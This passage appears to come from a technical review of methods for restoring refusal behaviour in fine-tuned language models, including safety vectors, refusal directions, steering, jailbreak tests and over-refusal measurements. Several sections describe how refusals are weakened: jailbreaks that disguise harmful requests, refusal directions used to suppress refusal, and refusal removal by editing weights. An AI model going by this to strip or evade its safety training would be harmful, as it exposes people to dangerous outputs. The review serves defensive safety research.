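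Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only a 7-billion-parameter model and left larger models and transfer between language models to future work. SafeMERGE, SafeGene and HyperSafe also test only models below 10 billion parameters. NeWTral tests the widest range of model sizes, and its results for each size are shown below. The rates are averages of its three harmfulness measures.

| Base model | Harmful before repair | Harmful after repair |
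|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9% | 7.5% |

The method still works above 70 billion parameters, but with it applied, the larger Llama model gave nearly three times as many harmful answers as the smaller one. The method did not get worse with size on Gemma, so size may not be the cause. These tests also used pretrained models with a learned correction, so they are weak evidence of how a vector like RESTA's would do on a large chat model.

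The newest model in the fine-tuning tests is Qwen3-1.7B, which is very small by current standards. RESTA, SafeMERGE, SafeGene, HyperSafe and NeWTral were all tested on dense models, which use every weight for every answer. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only a few of many parallel blocks. Fine-tuning might weaken refusal in some blocks and barely change others, so a correction would have to match that pattern. SafeGene's adapter changes only attention matrices, which usually process all the text in such models, so it may transfer more easily than a vector covering every weight.

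The closest evidence for reasoning models is *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, which trains a refusal adapter on the reasoning model itself. It shows that an adapter can add refusals to such a model, but not that a vector made from another model would.

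## How does a safety vector in the weights relate to a refusal direction in the activations?

A safety vector is a change to a model's weights, while a refusal direction is a direction in its activations, the numbers that the weights compute as the model processes a request. Changing a layer's weights changes the activations it produces, so a safety vector that restores refusals must do so by changing the activations for harmful requests.

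### Computing a refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B). Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. A token's list at a given layer is its activation, and we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction in this space drives refusal in chat models. To compute a candidate, one runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, averages the activations of each group at one layer and token position, and subtracts:

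r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

If the harmful requests average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), then the difference is r = (2, 0), and only the first number separates the groups. Researchers repeat this at many layers and positions and keep the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) both use this method, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute the candidates and 32 of each to choose among them. Adding the chosen direction to the activations of harmless requests must make the model refuse them. Adding a vector to activations is called activation steering. People can also use refusal directions to weaken refusal.

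Later researchers have questioned whether one direction is enough. *RefusalGuard* treats refusal as a cone, the set of all positive combinations of several basic directions. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), which covers models that read both images and text, computes a separate vector for each request, from its activation to the average activation of unsafe requests. It argues that a single global direction may work poorly for requests far from the average harmless one.

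### How fine-tuning changes the direction

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the refusal direction's length after fine-tuning, its cosine with the original direction, and how much refusal depends on it. These properties can change separately. A direction that keeps its angle but loses half its length still points towards refusal, but the activations for harmful and harmless requests are closer together.

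*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the cosine between the refusal direction and its original position as three models were fine-tuned. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply early in training, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers. The researchers guess that this drift contributes to the loss of safety.

Chhabra and colleagues measured how much one middle layer of a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat added along the refusal direction for 200 harmful requests. The amount was about a quarter lower than before fine-tuning. Almost none of the drop came from changes to that layer's own weights; it came from changes to earlier layers, which altered the layer's inputs. The layer where refusal weakens may therefore not be the one to repair, although they measured only one layer in one model.

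### From a weight change to an activation change

Let x be the activation that enters a layer and W the layer's weight matrix, so that the output is Wx. Adding a weight change D gives

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

while steering with a vector s at strength m gives

Wx + ms

Steering adds the same vector for every request. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes steering as a change to the layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. A weight change D adds Dx, which depends on the request because x is the layer's input.

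The simplest weight change has rank 1. It is a column r times a row aᵀ, and its effect is

Dx = r(aᵀx) = (a·x) r

A rank-one weight update raᵀ adds a·x times the direction r to the layer's output. The factor a·x measures how well the input x matches a, so the update is a conditional form of steering.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first input measures how closely a request resembles known harmful ones, and the second output controls refusal. Let r = (0, 1) and a = (0.8, 0), so D has rows (0, 0) and (0.8, 0). Suppose the model refuses when the second output rises by at least 0.6.

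| Request | Input x | a·x | Weight change adds | Steering by 0.8r adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 0.8), refuses | (0, 0.8), refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | (0.5, 1) | 0.4 | (0, 0.4), answers | (0, 0.8), refuses |
| Ordinary | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0), answers | (0, 0.8), refuses |

Steering makes the model refuse all three requests, while the weight change lets it distinguish between them. But the weight change can also cause over-refusal. With a scaling coefficient of 1.5, it adds 0.6 for the harmless but alarming request, which the model then refuses.

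Most safety vectors have a higher rank, but singular value decomposition splits each layer's part into rank-1 pieces:

Dx = σ₁(a₁·x) r₁ + σ₂(a₂·x) r₂ + …

Each piece of a safety vector steers in its own direction under its own condition. The vector can therefore write to several refusal directions at once, as a cone of refusal directions would require. Other pieces may be unrelated to refusal, such as those that carry the style of the training answers.

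Layers also affect one another. Ignoring the nonlinear steps between them, two changed layers give

(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂D₁x + D₂W₁x + D₂D₁x

The term W₂D₁x is the first layer's change after it passes through the second layer. Chhabra and colleagues found that this kind of effect dominates. The last term is the interaction between the two layers' changes. Doubling the scaling coefficient doubles the two middle terms but quadruples the last one, so the effect of a safety vector may not grow in proportion to its coefficient.

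### Turning a weight change into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use this link to convert weight changes into steering vectors. They scale a weight change by s, calculate how fast the activation at a chosen layer changes as s rises from zero, and average the result over many inputs. For a single linear layer, this gives the average of Dx. In the two-dimensional example, the average over the three requests is (0, 0.4). Adding that to every request would make the model refuse none of them, because averaging removes the condition. The method also ignores interactions between layers, which causes a second error. Kunda and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the square of s.

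They compared the two approaches on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. They trained a LoRA adapter for each style on each of three small models, then asked for one, two or all three styles at once. The table shows how often the answers had the requested style, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
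|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the weight changes, all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Steering vectors from the weight changes, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Steering vectors from differences of means, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

Weight arithmetic did far better than either kind of steering, but the comparison favours it because it changed every layer and the steering methods changed only one. The two steering methods had equal access to the model, and vectors derived from weight changes beat those computed like a refusal direction. Styles are also easier to combine than safety behaviours, since a model can use bullet points and analogies together but cannot both answer and refuse a request.

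### Safety Arithmetic

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek et al., 2024) corrects both the weights and the activations of the same model. The first stage changes the weights and amounts to RESTA with trimming and a larger coefficient. It subtracts the aligned weights from those of an unsafe copy to get a harm vector, the reverse of a safety vector. It then keeps the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values, multiplies them by a coefficient between 2 and 3, and subtracts the result from the target model's weights.

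The second stage steers the activations. The researchers run each of about 30 harmful questions through the model twice, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and record the activations at the last token. The main direction of the differences between the paired activations is the in-context safety vector. When the model is in use, they add 0.12 times this vector to the activations at every layer and token, then rescale each activation to its previous length. Unlike a refusal direction, this vector contrasts two answers to the same harmful question.

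Hazra and colleagues tested two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and three models fine-tuned for mathematics or code. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows harmful response rates averaged over AdvBench, DangerousQA, HarmfulQA and HEx-PHI. It leaves out a fifth test set because they made both vectors from its questions.

| Model | Original | Weights, whole vector | Weights, largest 10% | Activations only | Both stages |
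|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.7% | 24.1% | 13.2% | 16.6% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.1% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| WizardMath-7B | 74.1% | 50.6% | 51.2% | 75.5% | 33.8% |
| LlamaMath | 47.5% | 32.6% | 22.4% | 35.4% | 15.1% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 80.3% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 76.9% | 49.7% |

The weight stage with trimming did better than steering on every model, and the two together did best. Steering alone helped both aligned models but did nothing for WizardMath and little for the code model. After the weight stage, steering lowered WizardMath's rate by another 17 points, possibly because the researchers compute the steering vector from the model they are about to steer. A model that has lost most of its refusals may represent safe and harmful answers less distinctly, so the vector would point in a less useful direction until the weight stage repairs the model.

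Trimming 90% of the harm vector never raised the harmful response rate by more than 1.6 points, and on three models it lowered the rate by 10 points or more. This is further evidence that refusal does not depend on the smallest weight changes. Oddly, the whole vector did not help the aligned models. Its large coefficient may have damaged them, since Hazra and colleagues found that general knowledge fell sharply as they kept more of the vector's entries.

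The two stages together reduced the models' capabilities only slightly. MMLU scores fell by 1.3 points on Llama-2 and 1.9 on Mistral, and the two mathematics models each lost about a point on GSM8K. The refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests fell from 17.8% to 8.7% on Llama-2 and also fell on all three fine-tuned models, but it rose from 5.2% to 5.7% on Mistral.

A fall in over-refusal is surprising after a correction that adds refusals. When Zhao and colleagues applied RESTA with DARE to the same Llama-2 model, it refused 66% of the XSTest requests. Hazra and colleagues subtracted a much smaller part of their vector and also steered with a safe-answer direction. Either could explain the difference, but they did not measure over-refusal for each stage alone, so it is unclear which does.

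### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

Chhabra and colleagues take the opposite route from Kunda and colleagues and turn an activation direction into a weight change. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r of the original aligned model and adds a rank-1 change to one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W_new = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π projects onto the strongest directions in the layer's outputs on harmful requests. If h = Wx is the layer's old output, the new output is

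h_new = h + α (r·Πh) r

This is the conditional steering derived above, with a condition computed from the layer's own output. If Π kept every direction and r had length 1, the edit would multiply the layer's existing refusal signal by 1 + α. With α = 0.2, a signal of 0.5 for a harmful request would become 0.6, and a signal of −0.2 for a harmless one would become −0.24, slightly further from refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a similar rule to steer models that also read images. It strengthens refusal for activations aligned with the refusal direction and acceptance for the rest.

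Much of SPECTRA's selectivity may come from the factor r·Πh. Chhabra and colleagues credit the low rank of Π, but for Llama-2 they kept 2,096 or 3,096 of the 4,096 directions, about half or three quarters.

They tested SPECTRA on five public fine-tunes, using harmful requests from each model's own field. To measure over-refusal, they gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the refusals.

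| Fine-tuned model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Change in refusals of harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

SPECTRA made all five models safer, though it barely changed the Llama-2 finance model. The Gemma finance model's safety improved the most, but its general ability also fell the most, including a five-point drop on a test of yes-or-no questions.

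The original model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the medical Llama-2 model gave harmful answers 31% of the time. Adding its own refusal direction to the weights lowered this to 25%, and adding the original model's direction at the same layer lowered it to 4%. This is consistent with the WizardMath result in Safety Arithmetic, where a steering vector computed from the damaged model had no effect. It may therefore be worth keeping the original aligned model, or at least its refusal direction, for later repairs.

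### Over-refusal from weight edits and from steering

Chhabra and colleagues also measured over-refusal for five other methods on the same five fine-tuned models. The table shows the average rise in refusals of the Alpaca instructions.

| Method | What it changes | Rise in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Activations, for every request | 94.0 points |
| Conditional activation steering | Activations, for selected requests | 61.9 points |
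| Steer2Edit | Weights | 20.1 points |
| SafeMERGE | Weights | 15.0 points |
| Rank-one safety injection | Weights | 7.5 points |
| SPECTRA | Weights | 0.2 points |

Both steering methods caused far more over-refusal than any of the weight edits, as the two-dimensional example would predict. But a model whose refusal rate on harmless instructions rises by 94 points refuses nearly everything, so the researchers probably set the steering strength too high. They list the strengths they used for SPECTRA but not for the other methods, and do not report how safe the other methods made the models. A fair comparison would adjust each method to reach the same harmful response rate and then count refusals of harmless requests.

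The SafeMERGE result matters more for merging, because Djuhera and colleagues did not measure over-refusal themselves. With SafeMERGE, refusals of harmless instructions rose by 11 to 19 points, depending on the model. The refusal adapter that SafeMERGE mixes in is a likely cause. The test was easier for SPECTRA than for the other methods, because Chhabra and colleagues also used Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples when they computed its refusal direction. None of the six methods was tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

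### Does adding a safety vector bring the refusal direction back?

RESTA, LSSF and Safety Arithmetic report rates of harmful responses or refusals, but they do not measure the refusal direction before and after the repair. LSSF comes closest to connecting the safety vector to the refusal direction, because it uses activations on harmful requests to choose which parts of the vector to keep. SPECTRA shows that strengthening the original refusal direction can restore refusals, but other successful repairs may work differently.

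Fine-tuning can restore a behaviour without reversing the weight change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights along steering directions for refusal and for brevity, then fine-tuned the edited models. The fine-tuning changed the weights along the steering direction 1.7 to 4.1 times as much as along random directions, but it reversed at most 0.27% of the edit. The behaviour recovered anyway, so the fine-tuning must have restored it in another way. A safety vector might likewise restore refusal without reversing the edit that removed it.

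Applying the three measurements from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* to the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models would show whether a safety vector restores the original refusal direction. If it does, the direction should regain its original length, its cosine with the original should be nearly 1, and refusal should depend on it as much as before. If refusals return while the direction stays shortened or rotated, the safety vector is working through other directions.

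## Does restored safety survive jailbreaks and further fine-tuning?

A repaired model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. It may also lose the restored refusals when its owner fine-tunes it again on ordinary data.

Testing a repaired model on plain harmful requests doesn't reveal whether it is vulnerable to jailbreaks or further fine-tuning, because the test shows whether the model refuses but not how close it is to complying. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal signal is above 0.5. A plain harmful request produces a signal of 0.9 in the aligned model and 0.6 in the repaired one, so both refuse. If a jailbreak disguises the request and lowers the signal by 0.2, the aligned model still refuses at 0.7, but the repaired model complies at 0.4. Further fine-tuning that lowers the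 signal by the same amount has the same effect.

It is fairest to compare a restored model with the original aligned model on the same test, since the original has weaknesses too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.05% of plain harmful requests and about 17% of disguised ones.

### Refusal in the first few words

One explanation for this fragility is shallow alignment, the idea that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A base model tends to start answering a harmful request. Safety training makes an opening such as "I cannot" much more likely, and the rest of the refusal follows from it. If so, a disguised request or a small weight change that alters the opening can remove the whole refusal, and a repair that restores only the opening leaves the model vulnerable to the same failure.

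Huang, Chen and Dong derived a formula that helps explain why the opening matters so much. It gives the effect of a small change in the model's next-token scores on the probability of an acceptable answer. At each point in the answer, the formula multiplies the effect of the change by

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability, given the words so far, that the finished answer will be acceptable. If p is 0.5 before the first word, the factor is 0.25. If p is 0.99 after "I cannot help with that", the factor is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Each new word gives more information about how the answer will end, so on average the factor can only shrink as the answer continues.

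Huang, Chen and Dong instead attribute the importance of early tokens to the probability that the model reaches a particular sequence of words. Any one long sequence is less likely than its opening, but the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one, so this factor cannot by itself make early positions matter more.

The derivation does not show how deep the safety training of any particular model goes. One could test this for a safety vector by comparing the probabilities that the aligned and repaired models assign to each token of the same refusals. If the probabilities matched only in the first few tokens, the repair would be shallower than the original training.

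### Which repairs faced a harder test

Few researchers have tested a model that was both fine-tuned and repaired on anything but plain requests.

| Method | Test beyond plain requests | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA, Safe LoRA and IRR | Disguised requests | Three fine-tuned Llama-2 models |
| SPECTRA | Jailbreak prompts | A medical fine-tune of Llama-2 |
| SafePatching | Four jailbreak methods | Aligned Llama-2, with no task fine-tuning |
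| LSSF | Jailbreak prompts | Aligned Llama-3.1, with no task fine-tuning |
| Safety Arithmetic | Removal of refusal from the weights | Aligned Llama-2, with no task fine-tuning |
| SafeMERGE | None | – |
| SafeGene | None | – |

Wu and colleagues ran the first of these tests with Salad-Attack, a fixed collection of disguised requests from five sources, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The table shows harmful response rates averaged over the five sources. The original model's rate was 17.0%, calculated from the gaps Wu and colleagues report.

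| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | IRR | IRR with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.8% | 23.0% | 17.1% | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Code | 72.6% | 21.4% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Chinese | 43.8% | 11.1% | – | 14.7% | 13.6% |

All the repairs brought the models close to the original. IRR undid 93% of the damage from mathematics training and 97% from code training, and RESTA undid 87% and 92%. Safe LoRA matched the original after mathematics training, but it had also erased the new mathematical skill, so the repaired model was probably little different from the original. The table omits Safe LoRA's Chinese result because of the copying error noted earlier.

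These are good results for the repairs, but the repaired models still answered a far higher share of disguised requests than of plain ones. IRR's mathematics model answered 0.44% of the plain requests and 20.4% of the disguised ones.

Results also varied widely across the five sources, which the averages don't show. IRR's mathematics model answered 9% of the requests from one source and 40% of those from another. Safe LoRA's model ranged from 4% to 35%, and it did worst on the source where IRR's did best. Wu and colleagues report only an average for the original model, so their results don't show whether some kinds of disguise still work much better on a repaired model than on the original. The requests were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to a repaired model might do better.

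On the Chinese model, RESTA's rate was about six points lower than the original's. Wu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the drop could mean that the repaired model is safer or that it refuses more requests of every kind.

Zhao and colleagues' result for RESTA with DARE is much less favourable. The correction made an undamaged Llama-2 model easier to jailbreak, even though the model also refused far more harmless requests. It may have made the model more sensitive to alarming words without making it better at recognizing a harmful purpose. Because the model had no damage to repair, the result may be better evidence of the effects of overcorrection than of how well the method repairs damaged models.

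### Adding resistance to disguised requests

*LSSF* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, then added the low-rank part of the resulting weight change to the original model. On 1,000 prompts from DoAnythingNow, a separate collection of jailbreaks, this addition raised the refusal rate from 81% to 92%, matching the rate of the model trained directly on jailbreaks. A LoRA version of the training also gave 92%.

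A weight difference can therefore carry resistance to disguised requests, at least when the training that produced it included such requests. RESTA's vector comes from plain harmful questions, so it may carry less. Neither result shows that LSSF restores this resistance after fine-tuning, because the model had not been fine-tuned on a task. The researchers tested their repaired models only on plain requests. Giving those models the DoAnythingNow prompts and comparing their refusal rates with the original model's 81% would test whether LSSF restores the resistance.

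SafeMERGE and SafeGene both need more testing against jailbreaks. Models merged with SafeMERGE often gave fewer harmful answers than the original model, but this might not hold for disguised requests, because the method's safety adapter was trained on plain ones. Wang, Kou and colleagues tested SafeGene only on single-turn text requests and left multi-turn jailbreaks, multilingual attacks and tool-using models for future work.

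Zhe and colleagues found that merged models can share weaknesses of their common pretrained model even when every parent is aligned.

### Removing refusal after the repair

Hazra and colleagues tested whether Safety Arithmetic protects a model when someone with access to its weights tries to remove its refusals. They applied a published removal method to the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat, with and without Safety Arithmetic. When they tested both stages of Safety Arithmetic, they removed refusal after changing the weights and before steering the activations.

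| Protection | DangerousQA, before removal | DangerousQA, after | HarmBench, before removal | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 10.5% | Not reported | 26.4% |
| Weight stage | 6.0% | 12.5% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Both stages | 4.5% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 19.5% |

With both stages of protection, the attacked model gave fewer harmful answers than it did without protection. On DangerousQA, its rate of harmful answers was about the same as the original model's before any attack. On HarmBench, it lost most of the protection's benefit, and its rate can't be compared with the original model's because that figure is missing.

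Hazra and colleagues conclude that Safety Arithmetic gives an overall defence against attackers with access to the weights. But an attacker who can edit the weights can also run the model without steering, which leaves only the weight stage. That stage lowered the rate after removal from 26.4% to 22.0% on HarmBench but raised it from 10.5% to 12.5% on DangerousQA. The increase on DangerousQA is only about four answers, since the set has about 200 questions. DangerousQA is also a weak test of any defence, because the removal method raised the unprotected model's rate on it by just two points.

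### A second round of fine-tuning

The IRR, LSSF, Safety Arithmetic and SafeGene papers do not report measuring refusal after fine-tuning a repaired model again on ordinary data. The RESTA and SafeMERGE results covered earlier also come from models that were not fine-tuned again after the repair.

In some experiments, the harmful fine-tuning comes before the repair rather than after it. Wu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful questions and answers into mathematics data, fine-tuned a model on the mixture and then repaired it. IRR kept more mathematical skill than RESTA at similar levels of safety. *LSSF* varied the number of harmful examples in a model's training data from 500 to 25,000, and the refusal rate after the repair hardly changed. These tests show that a repair can work after heavier harmful fine-tuning, but not that its effect survives further fine-tuning.

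SafeGene's purpose is closest to this problem, because Wang, Kou and colleagues designed it for developers who keep updating a model with new data. But they fine-tuned each model in their experiments only once. In a real sequence, the second round would start from a model that already contains the first round's changes and the safety adapter.

Even a very small change to the weights can weaken refusal. Model editing changes a few weights to insert a piece of knowledge. When Hazra and colleagues used it to add single harmless answers to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average harmful response rate over four test sets rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. Applying Safety Arithmetic to only the edited layer and its neighbours then lowered the rate to 4.5%. They did not test editing a model that had already been repaired.

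### What the theory predicts

Huang, Chen and Dong describe two forces that change alignment during fine-tuning. The rebound force depends on the model's own answers and tends to push a strongly aligned model back towards its earlier behaviour. The driving force depends on the new training data. In the simplest version of the theory, where acceptable and harmful answers open with different tokens, their sum is

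−pΣaᵢ² + (1 − p)Σbᵢ² + Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ

Here p is the probability of an acceptable answer, and aᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ are the shares of acceptable answers, harmful answers and answers in the training data that open with token i. The first two terms are the rebound force, and the last is the driving force. A negative total means that training makes the model less safe.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and always opens its refusals with the same token, so Σaᵢ² is 1. Its harmful answers are spread evenly over five openings, so Σbᵢ² is 0.2. The rebound force is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88. If the refusals were also spread evenly over five openings, the force would be −0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.16, less than a fifth as strong. Ordinary training data contains few refusals and may share openings with harmful answers, which makes the driving force negative too.

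This suggests that refusals learned from near-identical examples would be the easiest to lose. A safety vector made by training an adapter on stock refusals might therefore be less durable than one made from varied refusals. Huang, Chen and Dong saw changes consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data. Their derivation assumes small updates and a roughly stable relationship between training on one example and its effect on another. The evidence for that assumption comes from short runs of full fine-tuning on base models, so applying the theory to a model repaired by weight arithmetic is a guess.

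Movement that the safety vector cannot reach can also add up over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. In the earlier two-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weights by (−0.4, 0.3), and the best repair along the safety vector left a shift of (0, 0.3). If a second round causes the same drift and the developer repairs it again, the remaining shift doubles to (0, 0.6). That shift is harmless if it contains only task learning, but any damage in it builds up with each round.

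Checking that the safety vector is still in the weights is not enough to show that safety survived, because refusals could disappear while the vector remains. The edits in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* similarly stayed almost intact but lost their effect.

The missing experiment would start with an aligned model fine-tuned on one task. Researchers would repair a copy of it, then fine-tune both the repaired and unrepaired versions on a second, harmless task. They would also fine-tune the original aligned model on the second task alone. If the repaired version lost much more refusal than the original, the repair would be more fragile than the safety training it replaced. The test should include plain and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless ones that sound alarming.

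### Repeating the repair

A repair that doesn't last may still be useful if it is easy to repeat. A developer who already has the safety vector can add it again without training. SafeGene's adapter is nearly as easy to reuse, since each new model needs only a small amount of data to readjust the adapter's strength in each layer.

A model that has already had alignment training may also recover faster when it sees alignment data again, even if later fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Huang, Chen and Dong call this the rehearsal priming effect and report it for both safety and the sentiment of the model's text. They attribute it to a trace that the first training leaves in the model's probabilities. The effect fits Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal. But it concerns further training, so it does not show that adding a safety vector becomes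 more effective with repetition.

Adding the same vector after every round can also overshoot. In RESTA's notation, if each round removes λ = 0.2 of the safety vector and the developer adds back γ = 0.5, the excess grows by 0.3 each time. After three rounds, the model is 0.9 of a safety vector beyond its aligned level, where over-refusal or a loss of general skill becomes likely. The developer could avoid this by choosing a new coefficient after each round, or by continuing to fine-tune the unrepaired weights and adding the vector once to each released copy. With the second option, the coefficient would have to offset the damage from all the rounds so far.
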